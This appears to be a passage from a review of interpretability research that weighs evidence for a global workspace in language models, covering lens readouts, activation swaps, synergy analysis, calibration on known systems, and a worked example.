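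The last row of the table is evidence against the researcher's conclusion that small models can have a workspace. When the models had to name something of their own choosing, the answer was almost never readable in the middle layers beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues start from representations that a model can report, so a model that fails this test shows only part of the pattern they describe. None of the four tests measured broadcast or a capacity limit.

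### Nine models that take images

Huang and Wang tested nine vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. In one experiment, they chose three objects in each of 100 photographs and asked about each object without naming it. A photograph counted as a success at a given layer if, for all three questions, the requested object's name outranked the other two. Random rankings would succeed $1/27$ of the time, or about 4%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was close to zero in early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions cannot explain most of the effect.

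Huang and Wang also extended the experiment in which one swap changes several facts about a country. They showed the models a flag and asked seven questions about the country: its name, three-letter code, capital, currency, continent, internet domain and calling code. They described each country with up to 35 J-lens vectors and replaced the part of the activation those vectors described with the corresponding part from a run on another flag. Replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the capital from Dublin to Tunis and the currency from EUR to TND, but the model did not give Tunisia's internet domain or calling code. Overall, the larger sets of vectors redirected most answers, while a single vector for the country's name worked much less well on everything except the name.

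These results show common use of country information in models that Anthropic did not build. One weakness, which Gurnee and colleagues' swaps avoid, is that the replacement comes from a run on the same question, and in late layers that run already contains the new answer. Huang and Wang excluded answer words when choosing the vectors, but the remaining vectors could still carry some of the answer. Replacing the same number of unrelated J-lens directions would show how much this matters.

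Another test bears on whether the J-space is a bottleneck. When Huang and Wang inserted 35 country-related directions into a run with a grey image, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered about 85% of the capitals. But those directions were both sufficient to recover the answer and necessary for the original one on only 15% of the questions. In all three families, larger models depended less on the country-related directions. The models may have had another way to find the capital, or the chosen directions may have missed part of the country's representation. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that country information has to pass through the part of the activation that the lens reads.

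The division into layer bands replicated less well than the effects of the swaps. In Qwen and DeepSeek, the arrangement of the J-lens vectors changed partway through the layers. In Gemma, the vectors stayed similar over much more of the depth, and in Gemma 3 12B they never spread over many dimensions. Yet in all three families, the question increasingly determined which object was readable in deeper layers. This agrees with the outside analysis that Hoel cites, in which open models reasoned in several steps without sharp bands. Huang and Wang report that readouts improve inside each model's estimated workspace, but they used the readouts to help estimate where the workspace was, so the result partly follows from their method.

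Huang and Wang also summarise a result that doesn't fit the pattern in Claude. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), Kawada and Kellis compared runs in which a model accepted a supplied answer with runs in which it didn't. They swapped either the part of the activation that J-lens vectors can reconstruct or the remainder. In Llama and Qwen, swapping the J-lens part didn't change how often the models accepted the answer, while swapping the remainder made them accept it less often. Deciding whether to trust a supplied answer looks like the kind of flexible judgement that should involve a workspace. But the remainder usually holds most of an activation's variance, so a fair comparison needs swaps of equal size.

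### Evidence from a method without a lens

If a model has a stage that combines information from many sources, researchers should be able to find signs of it without translating activations into words. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy, which is information that two components provide only in combination. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and $c$ is 1 when they differ. Knowing one flip says nothing about $c$, but knowing both determines it:

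$$I(a;c) = I(b;c) = 0, \qquad I(a,b;c) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If all three numbers were always equal, the information would instead be redundant, because $a$ or $b$ alone would be enough.

The researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output while a model wrote 100 tokens from a prompt. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information that persisted over time was synergistic and how much was redundant. They averaged both values for each head, ranked the heads on each, and subtracted one rank from the other. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the most synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, with more redundant ones near the input and output. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern when the researchers compared its experts, the blocks it divides its work among, instead of its heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start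 of training and emerged gradually.

Synergistic heads also mattered more to performance. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least. When the researchers trained only half the heads of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, choosing the synergistic half gave the largest improvement. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

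The noise results partly follow from the definitions. As the researchers point out, if two heads carry the same information, damaging one leaves the other as a backup. The random heads also came from all depths, while the synergistic ones came mostly from the middle, so the result may only show that middle layers matter more. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers would separate the effect of head type from the effect of depth.

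*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that analysing all the components together is intractable, so the researchers analysed pairs. A pairwise analysis would miss information that exists only in the combination of three heads. The measurement also uses only the size of each head's output, so it cannot identify what the heads are combining.

The synergistic core therefore supports a learned division between the middle layers and the rest, which the J-lens statistics also suggest. It doesn't support a bottleneck or broadcast, because two heads can combine information for a single reader. Nobody has yet shown that the synergistic heads are the ones that relay J-lens vectors between positions. Comparing the two lists of heads in one open model would be a simple test of whether the methods identify the same structure.

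Some evidence on capacity also comes from work that doesn't use a lens. According to Huang and Wang, Chun and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a model's states could be separated by the value of an intermediate result. The states were easy to separate when the model computed the result and again when a later step used it, but much harder to separate in between, although trained probes could still recover the value. Chun and colleagues interpret this as the model giving limited space to whatever it is currently computing. But because the value remained in the activations throughout, what changed may be how the value was represented more than whether it was available.

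### Minimum evidence for the five claims

Each of the five claims that researchers tend to run together needs a different kind of evidence:

| Claim about a content | Least evidence it needs | Control that could defeat it | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | A decoder recovers it from new texts more often than chance | A method that sees only the prompt's words does equally well | The model is thinking about it |
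| It is causally used | Changing it changes the output in the specific way that its meaning predicts | An equally large change along a matched direction has the same effect | The model cannot answer without it |
| It is in a capacity-limited store | Adding other contents weakens it while it is still needed | It falls in the ranking, but its score and causal effect stay the same | The store is a bottleneck |
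| It is broadcast | Many unlike operations read it in the same format | One edit changes several private copies at once | Every process in the model receives it |
| It is part of a workspace | All of the above hold for the same content, and when it fails to get in, many processes lose access to it together | Those processes still get it by another route, or nothing competes with it for entry | The whole model is organised as a global workspace |

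One precaution for every row is to fix the layers, the strength of the intervention and the threshold for success before seeing the results. If a researcher tries 20 independent settings, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

A fixed prediction can still leave open how to measure the result, as Rahbar's ignition index shows. Rahbar predicted that Huginn, a model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, would have the steepest transitions, because repetition resembles self-amplifying activity in the brain. Huginn's index was 111 when measured across layers, below the average of 130 for standard transformers, but 235 when measured across repetitions. The higher figure would support the prediction only if Rahbar had specified beforehand that the index should be measured across repetitions.

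Using several decoders helps if they are likely to make different mistakes. The logit lens, the J-lens and the R-lens all end with the same unembedding, so all three miss a concept that has no short name. Agreement between a J-lens vector and a vector built from average activations is more informative, because the averaged vector doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

Untrained networks and matched directions test different alternative explanations. A copy of the model with random weights shows which statistics come from the network's architecture or the text rather than from training, much as random labels provide a baseline for probes. Matched directions show whether an effect is specific to the proposed content. For J-lens vectors, these directions should be matched on average influence on the output as well as on the size of the change.

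Tests on held-out tasks guard against explanations that researchers fit to results they already know. For example, before ablating anything, researchers could use the proposed rule about passing on intermediate results to predict which of ten new tasks need the J-space. If five of the tasks turned out to need it, random guesses would get at least eight of the ten right only about 5% of the time.

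### Calibration on systems that people built

Researchers can check whether these tests identify the right organisation by trying them on a system whose organisation they already know. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, which engineers understand completely. They ran three video games on it and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors performed simple operations, such as steps in addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that one of them was specialised for *Donkey Kong*. An ablation that ruins a language model's answers to two-step questions but spares its sentiment classification could mislead researchers in the same way.

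Researchers can also check their methods on transformers built to run a known algorithm. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights. A researcher could write one program in which three operations read the same variable, and another in which each reads its own copy. If a proposed test of broadcast gave the same result for both, a positive result in Claude would be weak evidence of broadcast. A test that told the two programs apart might still fail on trained models, because their weights are much less tidy than compiled ones.

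Networks with a built-in workspace are closer to the real case because they still learn what to do with it. Huang and Wang describe a 2022 design by Goyal and colleagues that adds a few shared memory slots to a transformer. Input positions compete to write to the slots, and every position reads the result. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) used a workspace to chain operations. According to He and Wu, researchers have evaluated such networks by performance and ablation. These methods can show that a workspace helps, but not what the network does with it.

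He and Wu's test, which uses their stories about the football, is designed to identify that. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers take the message about who holds the football from the other story, insert it into the original one, and ask where the football is. There are three likely answers:

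- "Room" means that the module that stores people's locations ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the other story's answer, and the module merely passed it on.
- "Hospital" means that the message named Bill, and the module looked up where he is in the original story.

They first tried the test on four small networks, two built to pass on answers and two built to combine information. The test classified all 4,096 cases correctly. They then applied it to their main workspace models, which gave the combined answer in 97.2% of cases with the inserted message and 0.4% without it.

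The most instructive comparison is between two networks that differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch, where passing on the other story's answer and combining the information give the same result, also affected both in the same way. But on the test with three different answers, the first network passed on the other story's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the second combined the information in all 512.

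In another design, the modules hardly used the workspace. One module could read all the records and did the whole computation itself. Blocking everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. So a network built with a broadcast channel may not use it for broadcast.

He and Wu also trained networks whose workspace always mixed messages in equal proportions, so the messages did not compete. The test results were essentially the same. Their test therefore shows that a module uses the content it receives, but not that the content had to compete for entry.

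To test broadcast, they built a version with one sender and three receivers, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. A single inserted message produced the right combined answer at all three receivers in 84% of cases, up from 3%. The message worked by changing whose record the receiver looked up. When they left the message in place but restored the receiver's original memory query, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases in the main models.

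Applying this test to Claude would be harder, because researchers don't know in advance which components send information and which receive it. But He and Wu adapted the test to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at a point where they knew what information had to pass. The model generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

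A larger system with a known store may soon make a better calibration target. Huang and Wang mention the Global Key-Value Workspace, which Fountas and colleagues (2026) built into pretrained language models. The workspace selects part of the information the model has cached from earlier text and sends it back to all the model's components. Fitting a J-lens to such a model would show whether the lens finds the store where the model's designers put it.

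### When several explanations fit

Even with a well-calibrated method, more than one explanation may fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. In statistical terms, the explanation was not identifiable, which means the evidence did not single out one answer.

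A network that detects whether two bits differ shows how this can happen. One hidden unit, $p$, is 1 if either bit is 1. Another, $q$, is 1 only if both are. The output is $p - q$, which we could describe as "either, but not both". But the output can also be written as

$$y = p - q = (p + q) - 2q$$

For every input, $p + q$ is the number of ones, so we could also say that the network counts the ones and subtracts two when it finds two. Both descriptions are correct for every input, and they also match for every change to the hidden units because the two formulas are algebraically identical. No further experiment on this network can therefore show whether it "really" counts.

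If the network were part of a larger one, we could check which other components use these units. If a later component used $p + q$ to compute the number of ones, we would have a reason to treat the count as a variable in its own right. This is one reason to study how components use a representation, as well as how editing it changes the final answer.

Claims about a workspace face a similar ambiguity. Efficient reuse of a common format predicts the country swaps as well as a limited shared store does, so the swaps can't be used to tell which description is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary, and that successful prediction and control may be enough for practical purposes. Either description may be enough for someone who wants to monitor a model, for example. But to claim that the model has a workspace, a researcher has to find a case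 where the two descriptions predict different results, such as when the store would be full.

### An example: "Paris" in layers 20 to 40

Suppose a 60-layer model completes "The river that runs through the capital of France is the" with "Seine", and at the last token the J-lens ranks "Paris" first in layers 20 to 40.

The readout alone lets us say only that these activations contain something that makes the model more likely, on average over texts, to say "Paris". The model may have worked out the city before layer 20, in a format that the lens cannot read. After layer 40, "Seine" may have outranked "Paris" without "Paris" becoming any weaker. As a basic check, "Paris" should disappear from the readout when the prompt asks about Italy. If it doesn't, the readout may reflect something common to all such prompts.

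Next, we swap "Paris" for "Rome" in those layers, and the answer becomes "Tiber". Equally large changes along unrelated directions don't change the answer, and swapping "Seine" for "Tiber" directly starts to work only at higher layers. These results support the claim that the model uses a representation of Paris to find the river on this prompt, but they don't rule out that it has other ways to find it.

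He and Wu's design would make the result more specific. We could take the J-space component from a prompt that asks which language people speak in the capital of Italy and insert it into the original prompt. The answer "Seine" would mean the insertion had no effect, "Italian" would mean the component carried the other prompt's answer, and "Tiber" would mean the model combined the other prompt's city with the original question about rivers.

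For a many-function test, we apply the same swap to 20 tasks, which include recalling facts about the city, counting the letters in its name, comparing its latitude with Madrid's and planning a route. If 15 answers change as expected, we can say that those 15 tasks respond to the same edit. To say that they share a common format, we also need to show that the relevant components read the city along nearly the same direction. We should also report the five failures, since they may show the limits of the broadcast.

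In the capacity test, the model has to remember unrelated things for a later question while it answers the one about the river. As we add more of them, we measure both the score for "Paris" and the effect of swapping it for "Rome". If both decline although the model still needs the city, we may say that "Paris" is competing for limited capacity. If the swap eventually has no effect but the model still answers "Seine", the model must be reaching the answer by another route, and the store is not a bottleneck for this question. If the model instead starts to fail on the river, the letter count and the latitude comparison at the load where "Paris" drops out, we would have initial evidence for a workspace.
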